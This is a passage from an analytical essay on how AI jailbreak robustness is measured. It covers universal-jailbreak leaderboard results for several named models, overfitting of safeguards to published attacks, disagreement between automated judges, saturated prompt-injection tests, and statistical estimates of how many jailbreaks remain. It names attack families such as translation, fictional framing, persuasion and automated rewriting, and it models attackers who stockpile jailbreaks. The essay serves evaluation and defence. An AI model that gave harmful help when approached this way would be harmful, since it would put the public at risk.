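| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal in at least one domain. The number of universal attacks therefore depends heavily on who chooses the attacks, although the models ranked in the same order either way. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the combinations where one kind of attack did well were nearly always those where the other did. Timm and colleagues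 also converted the random results into estimated costs, which differed between models by more than a hundredfold.

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol make the other two models' failures more informative. In the Bayesian example, the evaluator had to guess how likely a careful developer was to block a known attack. Here, two developers blocked the whole set well enough that no attack reached the threshold, which shows that this was possible. Most of the attacks were also newly written, so they tested more than whether a company had blocked text already in circulation.

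Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided attacks that were universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed similar or rose. Grok 4.5 also had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search. If SpaceXAI had fixed the underlying techniques, they should have stopped working in every domain. It seems more likely that the company strengthened its protections for biology specifically. When the team sent Grok 4.5 harmful requests without any jailbreak, SpaceXAI's service blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks.

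The automated judge may also have contributed to the zero for biology. When the team checked it against human labels on 600 responses, it rarely labeled a harmless response a success, but it missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, even a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the threshold. The errors can't have been that evenly spread, since ten biology jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero is less certain in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed 11% of real jailbreaks.

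Timm and colleagues state plainly that "Meeting this Minimal Standard does not guarantee a secure model". The standard leaves out some kinds of jailbreak, including all adaptive attacks, as well as other types of harm. Even within the attacks it covers, the random test was a small sample. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below about 0.3%, because

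$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05.$$

The team estimates that its material allows more than 100 million different attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. That is an upper limit, and the real number for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be zero, but the test does not rule out many universal jailbreaks among the attacks the team did not draw.

The leaderboard also can't rank the models that pass. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so the results don't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on them. A system that refused everything would pass too. These defects are serious in a ranking but matter less in a minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models and domains need closer testing. Both uses only require identifying the models that fail.

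Before publishing, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its findings so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Google and SpaceXAI can now patch the attacks that worked, and Timm and colleagues expect weaknesses this easy to find to be easy to patch. A future Gemini or Grok may therefore pass the same 1,500 attacks only because its developer patched those that worked. Another failure would be harder to excuse than the one in July, because the developer has now been given the findings.

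## Why can scores on known attacks improve while a model stays easy to break?

A developer can raise a model's score on known attacks by fitting its safeguards to those attacks. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that a system learns the examples it was trained on but does much worse on new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

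### How a fixed attack set loses its value

The most direct cause is training on the published attacks. In most uses of machine learning, training on known examples also helps with new ones, because future inputs tend to resemble past ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that security is different because attackers can try something unlike anything in the training data, and the public collections of attacks are small.

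Training a model against one attack can also protect it from similar attacks while leaving it vulnerable to different ones. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that trained a model against an automated search attack. The model also resisted other attacks that pursued the same target responses, so its resistance was not limited to the specific strings used in training. But it remained vulnerable when a second language model rewrote the request, because that attack relied much less on those target responses. Testing the defence only on attacks similar to the one used in training would have made it look robust.

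A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, and the easiest difference to learn may have nothing to do with harm. If most published jailbreaks are long and share a few stock phrases, a classifier can score well by flagging long prompts that contain those phrases. Public datasets of harmful requests also lack variety. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common datasets consist mainly of short, repetitive, single-message requests in English. They suspect that this helps explain why fairly naive rephrasings and translations have worked as jailbreaks.

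Scores on a fixed set of attacks can mislead even if nobody trains on the set. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a defence, each of which would block 50% of attacks in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 attacks. Chance alone moves each result by about 5 points, so the best of the 20 will typically block about 59. The team keeps that version and reports 59%, though it would block about 50 of 100 new attacks. This calculation assumes that chance affects each version independently, and the overstatement would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same attacks. The same selection happens across a field when many teams test on one public set and publish the defences that did well.

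### Dividing the headline score

An evaluator can detect overfitting by keeping some of her attacks private. In a hypothetical example, she runs 200 attacks in round one, then publishes 120 and keeps 80 private. Both sets succeed 50% of the time in round one. In round two, the published attacks succeed 5% of the time and the private ones 45%.

| Invented case | Number of attacks | Successes in round one | Successes in round two |
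|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | 120 | 60 (50%) | 6 (5%) |
| Private attacks | 80 | 40 (50%) | 36 (45%) |
| All attacks | 200 | 100 (50%) | 42 (21%) |

The headline success rate fell from 50% to 21%, but 24 of those 29 points come from the extra fall among the published attacks. If publication had made no difference and the published attacks had fallen only to 45%, like the private ones, the headline rate would have been 45%. An attacker with access to attacks like the private ones has lost very little. If each attack succeeds independently 45% of the time, at least one of three will succeed 83% of the time, compared with 88% in round one.

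Even the 5-point fall among the private attacks may be chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{80}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{80}}\approx0.079,$$

or 7.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the result is compatible with anything from a 20-point fall to a 10-point rise. For a 5-point fall to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 800 private attacks.

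That formula treats the two rounds as separate samples, although she ran the same attacks in both. Comparing each attack's results across the two rounds can remove some of the noise. In the most favourable case, four attacks stopped working and none started working. If changes in either direction were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so this is still weak evidence of an improvement.

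Sets of this size are normal. Beyer and colleagues report that the common datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some studies use only 40 or 50. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate. That interval does not account for randomness in the model's answers or for differences between real requests and those in the test.

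The 40-point difference between the published and private attacks in round two is much easier to establish. Its standard error is about 5.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But to attribute the difference to publication, we have to assume that the two sets of attacks were equally hard to block at the start. Their equal scores in round one support this only roughly, because the true rates could still have differed by about 14 points.

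Equal scores against one model also don't guarantee that a general improvement would affect both parts equally. Researchers may prefer to publish attacks that are simple to explain, and better refusal training might stop simple attacks first. The published part's score would then fall further even if the developer had never seen those attacks. Choosing the 120 attacks at random would remove this bias, though chance differences could remain.

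Publishing some of the attacks can also lower the score on the private ones. If the evaluator wrote all 200 attacks, some private ones probably resemble published ones, and a reasonably broad patch will block both. This protection is real but may not extend to an attacker with different habits. The private score therefore measures how well the safeguards hold against more attacks by this evaluator.

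### A different judge or more tries

A score can also change because of how it is measured. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of judging the responses.

The simplest judge was keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. For the third, a language model followed a set of graded scoring instructions from earlier research. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The published rule combines these into a score between 0 and 1:

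$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success. Under the published rule, an answer rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 3 and 4 passes. The results for three kinds of attack, combined over the three models, show how much measured success depends on the judge.

| Kind of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Graded judge |
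|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attacks ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the graded judge. In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers read from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, but the response gives the attacker nothing. An evaluator who used keywords in one round and the graded judge in the next could report a fall of 93 points even if the model had not changed.

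She couldn't correct for the switch with a fixed adjustment either, because the graded judge was far stricter than the classifier on translation attacks and far more lenient on fictional scenarios. The graded judge may also be wrong, since Nguyen and colleagues did not check it against independent human labels. In a much larger comparison of more than 5 million responses, Beyer and colleagues found smaller but still serious disagreements. Success rates from two widely used judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though those models all derived from the same base model.

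Changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues first gave a rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and a fictional-scenario attack one response per request. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenarios on 32%. When they cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and allowed five responses to each fictional scenario, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenarios rose to 66%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of responses from that of the number of starting points for rewriting, because both changed.

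Repeated tries can succeed where a single try fails, even without a jailbreak, as Chouldechova and colleagues found. When Nguyen and colleagues put the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 once each, it gave no successful answers. When they put each request to it 100 times, the graded judge counted at least one success on half of the requests. The researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%.

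More tries also multiply the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks one response in 200 as harmful. After 100 tries per request, the attacker will appear to have succeeded on 39% of requests:

$$1-(1-0.005)^{100}\approx0.39.$$

Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially when an attack gets many tries. They also show that small technical choices can matter as much as the judge. They ran one search attack on the same open model under several reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as conversation formatting and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation, it was 47%. If a developer changes such a default between two rounds, the resulting change in the score could be mistaken for a patch or the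 loss of one.

In the 200-attack example, a stricter judge in round two would probably have lowered the scores of both parts, so it would not obviously explain the gap between them. It could still create a gap if the parts contained different kinds of attack. If most of the published attacks were translations, moving from keywords to a graded judge would make their success rate drop sharply, while the rate for private attacks would drop much less. The evaluator can rule this out by saving the round-one responses and rescoring them with the new judge. A change in the number of tries is harder to undo, because she would need the old model to generate the missing responses.

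Beyer and colleagues also present the case against worrying too much about this noise. Small tests cost little to run, let academic teams try ideas quickly, and are enough when an effect is large. Machine learning has also made progress in other areas with flawed metrics. These are good arguments for using small tests to find promising methods, but they are weaker for repeated safety evaluations, where someone may rely on a difference of a few points to decide whether a new model is safer than the last.

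### Which benchmarks are protected against ageing?

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how well benchmarks avoid misleading their users. Their method, BenchRisk, draws on how engineers assess the risk of equipment failure. The team read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could give its users faulty information, and 196 precautions against them.

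Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, which the team estimated by expert judgement, and a likelihood that starts at 1. Precautions reduce one or both, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes. For example, the team gives a severity of 0.8 to developers running a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is $0.8\times0.3=0.24$ and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. The effects of several precautions multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. The team then converts the total for each of five qualities to a scale from 0 to 100.

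One of the five is longevity, meaning protection against failures that make a benchmark less reliable over time, such as developers training on the test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, scored 75 for longevity. ARC-AGI-Private, a secret set of reasoning puzzles used in competitions, scored 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28. Anthropic's public collection of red-team attacks from 2022 scored 5, and several other safety benchmarks scored 0. The public version of the ARC puzzles scored 9. The two versions received similar marks for correctness, so most of the difference between them comes from secrecy and related precautions.

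McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the aims of the people who make benchmarks. Academic researchers are expected to release their data so that others can repeat and build on their work. MLCommons wanted AILuminate to inform companies' decisions, which a test that every model soon passes can't do, so MLCommons keeps even the judge secret. If developers had the judge, they could build it into their systems, block every response it marked unsafe, and get a perfect safety score without having seen a single test prompt. Their systems would then be fitted to the judge, including its mistakes.

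The longevity score counts precautions and does not measure how fast a benchmark loses its value. McGregor and colleagues tried to check whether benchmarks with better longevity scores last longer by looking at how quickly models' scores approached perfection. Only seven benchmarks were old enough and had a human score for comparison. Models improved most slowly on ARC-AGI-Private, which had the best longevity score of the seven, but the team says the sample is far too small for conclusions and that it needs more long-lived benchmarks to validate the measure. The ARC puzzles may also have lasted because they were unusually hard for language models, in which case secrecy would explain less of the result.

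There are other reasons to treat the scores as rough. When five members of the team separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. BenchRisk also accepts benchmark makers' statements about their own practices without requiring proof, and someone who worked on AILuminate helped write the BenchRisk study. These problems make small differences between benchmarks hard to interpret, but the gap between 75 and the scores near zero is so wide that the typical public benchmark is still unlikely to be well protected.

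### How developers have changed their own tests

Developers replace tests when models score too well on them. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5's safety, OpenAI called an older set of requests for prohibited content "relatively saturated" and said a harder set would replace it. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish them. Those requests were not jailbreaks, but OpenAI has since given the same reason for dropping two tests of prompt injection, the family of attacks that includes agent hijacking.

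OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results from two tests, in which a perfect score is 1. One used known attacks on connectors, which link the assistant to outside services. The other used stronger versions of such attacks, in largely the same format, against the model's search and function-calling tools.

| Model | Known attacks on connectors | Stronger attacks on search and function-calling |
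|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.4 was almost perfect against the known attacks but fell about 30 points short against the stronger ones. Anyone who saw only the connector test would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem with GPT-5.2. The two tests involve different tools, so the attacks' strength may not explain the whole gap. Scores in the second column also rise steadily, which suggests that the models did become more robust, though more slowly than the first column implies.

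By September, OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models saturate them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It now uses attacks from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system. On indirect injections, where the instructions come from outside material, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, it reached 99.99%, which OpenAI already describes as saturated, although it introduced these evaluations only in July, with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with this attacker's style. A further evaluation, which OpenAI ran with an outside company, Gray Swan, offers some protection against that problem.

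OpenAI has also changed its jailbreak tests. For GPT-5.6 it reported results from attackers that adapt during a conversation, and called them "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a stated number of attempts, so a single error by the automated grader can turn a pass into a failure. OpenAI therefore expected results to vary more at high numbers of attempts.

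For Astra, OpenAI reported results on a fixed set of jailbreaks alongside the adaptive test. Attacker models had produced the fixed set when instructed to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused at lower rates. OpenAI says this is to be expected because the attacks targeted earlier models.

This method can make a new model look better even if it is no more robust. For example, two models might each be vulnerable to a separately chosen random set of 100 attacks out of 1,000. If a tester collects the 100 attacks that work on the old model and tries them on the new one, about 10 will succeed. The success rate falls from 100% to 10%, although both models have the same number of weaknesses. A set built against the new model would favour the old one just as strongly. Real models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, which would shrink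 the effect. OpenAI's attackers may also have included attempts that failed against the older models, which would shrink it too.

Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, as a precaution against ordinary overfitting. If Astra had learned to resist only the training attackers, it should have done worse on that half. But Astra would still have an advantage on both halves, because the attacks were aimed at older models. The adaptive test is better evidence because its attackers respond to whichever model they face. OpenAI also kept those attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, so its advantage is unlikely to be entirely an effect of the fixed set. Both tests omit the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the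 model in use.

In February, Anthropic (2026) added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6. This also suggests that the earlier tests had become too easy. However, the phrase covers safeguards in general, and the harder tests may supplement the old ones rather than replace them.

Replacing a saturated test makes it possible to tell models apart again, but makes it harder to track scores over time. OpenAI warns that scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore runs earlier models on the current tests and reports the results side by side. The earlier models may have been updated since launch, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's results is not necessarily the version people began using in July. If OpenAI has patched Sol since then, the comparison will understate how much Astra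 improves on the original Sol.

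## Does each patched jailbreak leave fewer to find?

The number of jailbreaks a developer has patched doesn't show how much harder it has become to find another, because that also depends on how many there were at the start. Suppose a model has 40 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find. After the developer patches 20 of them, an attacker needs about twice as long to find one that works. If the model has 40,000, patching 20 lengthens the search by only 0.05%.

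Nobody can count the remaining jailbreaks directly. Software engineers have the same problem with security holes, so they estimate how many remain from how quickly discoveries slow down and how often separate searchers find the same hole.

### Gaps between discoveries

A reliability-growth model describes how a product fails less often as engineers remove its faults. The simplest one, the Goel-Okumoto model, assumes that the discovery rate is proportional to the number of faults remaining. If a product starts with $N$ faults and $b$ is the rate at which people discover each one, the expected rate of discovery at time $t$ is

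$$\text{rate}(t)=Nbe^{-bt}.$$

With 100 jailbreaks and $b=0.05$ per month, testers at first find about five a month, or one every six days. Once the developer has patched 50, the gap between finds grows to 12 days, and after 90 patches it is two months. If the model has 100,000 jailbreaks and testers start at the same pace, patching 90 leaves the gap at six days. Lengthening gaps therefore suggest that patching is leaving noticeably fewer jailbreaks to find, while steady gaps suggest that a very large number remain.

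In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a US government index of software vulnerabilities. He fitted trends to four products, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no significant decline in any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he expected to exaggerate any slowdown, still gave a half-life of about two and a half years. He could not rule out a constant discovery rate, in which case the supply of vulnerabilities would be effectively infinite.

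Rescorla used this result to question whether people should disclose vulnerabilities at all. If $p_r$ is the chance that an attacker rediscovers a hole that its finder keeps quiet about, disclosure lowers the expected cost of intrusions only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub})>C_{pub},$$

where $C_{priv}$ is the cost of attacks while only a few people know about the hole and $C_{pub}$ is the cost once everyone does. If secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as public ones, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 80%. With an endless supply of holes, it would be close to zero.

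This conclusion applies less well to jailbreaks than his method does. Much of the harm to the public in his calculation comes from customers installing patches slowly. A developer that runs its model as an online service can patch it for everyone at once, often before anyone publishes the jailbreak. Rescorla wrote that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), did find a slowdown, using better data on a single product. They searched old versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to establish when each of 140 vulnerabilities entered the code. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would explain. Using a fitted model, they estimated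 that the expected time between reports rose from about 20 days at the start of the study to 42 at the end.

Under the same model, people had reported an estimated 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. But these estimates depend heavily on the model. If the discovery rate were proportional to the number of vulnerabilities remaining, the same fall in the rate would mean people had found only 53%, leaving about 77. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models and only one fitted acceptably, so the evidence for a decline is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number remaining.

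They also had no record of how hard people were looking. If half the searchers had lost interest, reports would have fallen similarly. More searching can also raise the count. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious hole in the encryption software OpenSSL, the project became much more active, and by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody has searched much. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell with the number of fixes.

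Later studies suggest that depletion happens in some products but is not a general rule. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both products became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was not necessarily safer. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no significant rise or fall in security bugs across projects, though some individual projects had strong trends.

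Even OpenBSD improved slowly compared with the pace at which AI models are replaced. Half of the vulnerabilities found in its original code took at least 2.6 years to find, and 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged since the first. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model can inherit some of its predecessor's jailbreaks and introduce others, so new jailbreaks may replace the patched ones before anyone can measure a slowdown in discoveries.

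### Overlap between searchers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can use the same method, capture-recapture, on jailbreaks. Suppose two teams independently attack the same model. The first finds 30 jailbreaks and the second finds 20, and 3 appear on both lists. The first team therefore found 15% of the second team's jailbreaks. If it also found 15% of all the jailbreaks there are, the total is

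$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{30\times20}{3}=200,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers the teams found and $m$ is the number they share. Together the teams have found 47 different jailbreaks, so about 153 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on just three matches. One match would have given a total of 600 and six would have given 100, and chance could plausibly produce either.

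Now suppose that both teams read the same posts about jailbreaks before they start, and both find 10 of the same jailbreaks instead of 3. The estimate drops to $30\times20/10=60$. Together they have found 40 different jailbreaks, so only about 20 seem to remain, even though the developer has fixed nothing.

A patch between the two searches has the opposite effect. If the developer blocks the first team's 30 jailbreaks before the second team begins, the second team can't find any of them, so the overlap is zero and the formula gives an infinite total. Both teams therefore need to attack the same frozen system, without access to each other's results or to a common source.

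An estimate based on overlap can be too low even when nobody publishes anything, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks. Suppose a model has 20 easy jailbreaks and 1,000 hard ones. The first team finds 15 easy and 15 hard, and the second finds 12 easy and 8 hard. On average, they will share nine easy ones and almost no hard ones, so the estimate will be about 67, while the true total is 1,020.

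Rescorla suspected that software has some obvious security holes that several people find and a large number of others that searching barely reduces. If jailbreaks are similar, early patches will make discoveries less frequent and stop many casual attackers. The rate of discovery will then level off, with most jailbreaks still left to find.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on how often different people find the same software vulnerabilities. It draws on a private group's records of more than 200 exploits for zero-days (vulnerabilities with no public fix), collected over 14 years. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the vulnerability, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile.

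The overlap was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Two teams could therefore have almost no findings in common after a few weeks, but would have many in common after several years. An overlap percentage means little without the period it covers.

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low overlap can mean either that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are very hard to find. If they are dense, an attacker who loses one will soon find another, but if they are very hard to find, most attackers will never find any. How much effort each find took helps to distinguish the two cases. If teams each find a new jailbreak every day and still share almost none, jailbreaks are probably dense.

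Security researchers also disagree about whether searchers are independent. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a post in a mailing-list thread about Rescorla's paper, Simon (2004) objected that in his experience the bugs he found were correlated with those others were likely to find. His reason was that people with experience in a field tend to think in similar ways. Rescorla disputed that reason and replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. If Simon is right, searchers will overlap more than chance predicts, and capture-recapture will give totals that are too low. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups and public researchers may look for different things with different techniques, which would reduce the overlap and make the total too high.

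Automated searchers also tend to miss flaws that others find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how many of 95 known software vulnerabilities ten AI models could rediscover. The best model found 65 in four passes, while all the models together found 84. Someone who ran only the best model and saw its later passes add little could conclude that almost nothing was left. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), two ways of guiding an automated search for jailbreaks each found successful attacks that the other missed.

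### What counts as one jailbreak?

These methods all require someone to decide whether two finds are the same. This was difficult even for software, where Ozment and Schechter could usually locate the faulty code. They found it hardest to decide whether a group of related reports described one vulnerability or several, and they merged closely related reports that arrived within a few days of each other.

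Jailbreaks can be counted in more than one way because they don't correspond to specific faulty lines of code. FAR.AI's 67 techniques make more than 100 million possible attacks, and an evaluator could reasonably use either number as the total. A developer that blocks one technique has removed a noticeable share of the 67, but it may have removed millions of attacks and still have tens of millions left. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measures the variety of jailbreaks both by how similar their texts are and by how many clusters of tactics they use, and the two measures can disagree.

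The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next find will be of a kind nobody has seen before. If testers have collected $n$ finds, and $T$ kinds have appeared exactly once, this chance is about $T/n$. Testers don't need to know the total number of kinds to use the estimate, but the problem of counting remains. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large samples even if the number of kinds is infinite.

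For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports through HackerOne during a bounty programme. If sorting them by wording gave 90 kinds that appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report would be a new kind would be about 80%. If sorting them by mechanism gave only 6 such kinds, the estimate would be about 5%. Both groupings are invented, but they show why *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts the Good-Turing method to machine learning, treats defining a "species" (here, a kind of jailbreak) as a key step.

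Publication distorts this estimate too. If 50 more people submit copies of a famous jailbreak that already appears several times in the reports, the wording-based estimate falls from 80% to 55%, although the developer has fixed nothing. The estimate also applies only to people who search the way the bounty hunters did. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) explains that tests of AI systems usually aim to cover how people will use the system after release. For jailbreaks, that use includes attackers changing their methods once the old ones stop working.

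The most useful unit to count is probably the underlying weakness, since a developer wants to know how many separate problems it still has to fix. Even then, the effect of a report depends on the patch, which may remove a whole weakness or only a tiny part of one. A patch may also protect only one subject, as seems to have happened with biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

Software patches can also be incomplete. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), AI agents attacked and repaired software with undisclosed vulnerabilities. After a defending agent had stopped the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). This shows that stopping one exploit often leaves others, but 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches, because many of the intervals came from the same sessions and some covered unfinished repairs.

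The comparison with software therefore works best for a frozen system, a fixed definition of a jailbreak and a known amount of effort. Under those conditions, an evaluator can reasonably treat longer gaps between discoveries as evidence that fewer jailbreaks remain. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) accounts for effort by plotting successful jailbreaks against the number of attack strategies tried, so a month without testing doesn't look like progress. The comparison is much weaker for a commercial model, because one round of retraining can remove many jailbreaks and create new ones.

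### Attackers who wait

Counts of reported jailbreaks also miss the ones that people keep to themselves. This is an old worry in software security. In the 2004 thread, Rescorla quoted Arnold Reinhold, who thought that terrorists, organised criminals and hostile governments were probably stockpiling vulnerabilities.

A July 2026 blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, turns this idea into a simple model. In it, an attacker has found a strong jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable AI model. Waiting is risky because the developer may improve its safeguards or someone else may report the jailbreak, but a more capable AI model could do more for the attacker.

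Let $h$ be the half-life of the jailbreak, meaning the time in which its chance of still working halves. Let $\tau$ be the time it takes for the capability of models to double. After a delay of $\Delta$ months, the chance that the jailbreak still works is $2^{-\Delta/h}$. The model assumes that its value rises by one unit with each doubling, so that it is worth 1 today, 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The expected value is therefore

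$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right).$$

The best time to use the jailbreak comes when the gain from waiting a little longer exactly offsets the added risk. Setting the derivative of $U$ to zero gives

$$1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}=\frac{h}{\tau\ln 2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right).$$

The post uses a $\tau$ of about 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. The attacker's best delay before using the jailbreak is then about 4.4 months ($8.7-4.3$) if the half-life is six months, almost zero if it is three months, and about 13 months if it is twelve months.

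If many attackers reason like this, the jailbreaks that evaluators see will be weaker than the best ones that exist. Reports might become rare before an important release and surge after it, and an evaluator who looked only at the quiet period would wrongly conclude that few jailbreaks were left, when attackers were holding them back. According to the post, some skilled groups may also not have started looking for jailbreaks yet, because current models are too weak to be useful to them.

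The incentive to wait is fairly small in the six-month example. Waiting raises the attacker's expected value by about 22%, but it carries a 40% chance that the jailbreak stops working before the attacker uses it. An attacker who needs money now, or who dislikes risk, might well decide not to wait.

The result also depends on how value grows, and the post acknowledges that its assumption could be wrong in either direction. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker with a six-month half-life would do best to wait indefinitely, because the value would always grow faster than the risk. If more capable models were no more useful for the crime, the attacker would gain nothing by waiting. METR's figure doesn't settle this, since a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as profitable to misuse.

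The half-life is even less certain. The post mentions Ablon and Bogart's median survival time of about five years for software zero-days, which gives a delay of almost seven years in the formula. Few jailbreaks are likely to survive that many years of model changes. A constant half-life is also unrealistic, because much of the risk that a jailbreak stops working comes all at once, when a developer releases a new model or redesigns its classifiers.

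The model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, but an attacker may be able to use it many times without being noticed. Waiting makes sense only if using the jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover it. If a developer never patches, a jailbreak has a very long half-life, so the formula gives a very long wait, even though the attacker could use the jailbreak today and again on the next model. The post acknowledges that some developers do not strengthen their safeguards after new attacks, so its argument applies mainly to companies that monitor their users and patch quickly.

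The post offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. Developers can rely less on what attackers choose to reveal by paying their own testers to search at a steady rate. If outside reports become rarer but the paid testers find new jailbreaks as quickly as before, undiscovered jailbreaks are probably not running out. When jailbreaks surface after a major release, evaluators can also try each one on the previous model. A burst of attacks that work on both models would be consistent with stockpiling, but it could equally come from people who started looking only when the new model attracted their attention.

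## Can the time or cost of breaking a model be compared across test rounds?

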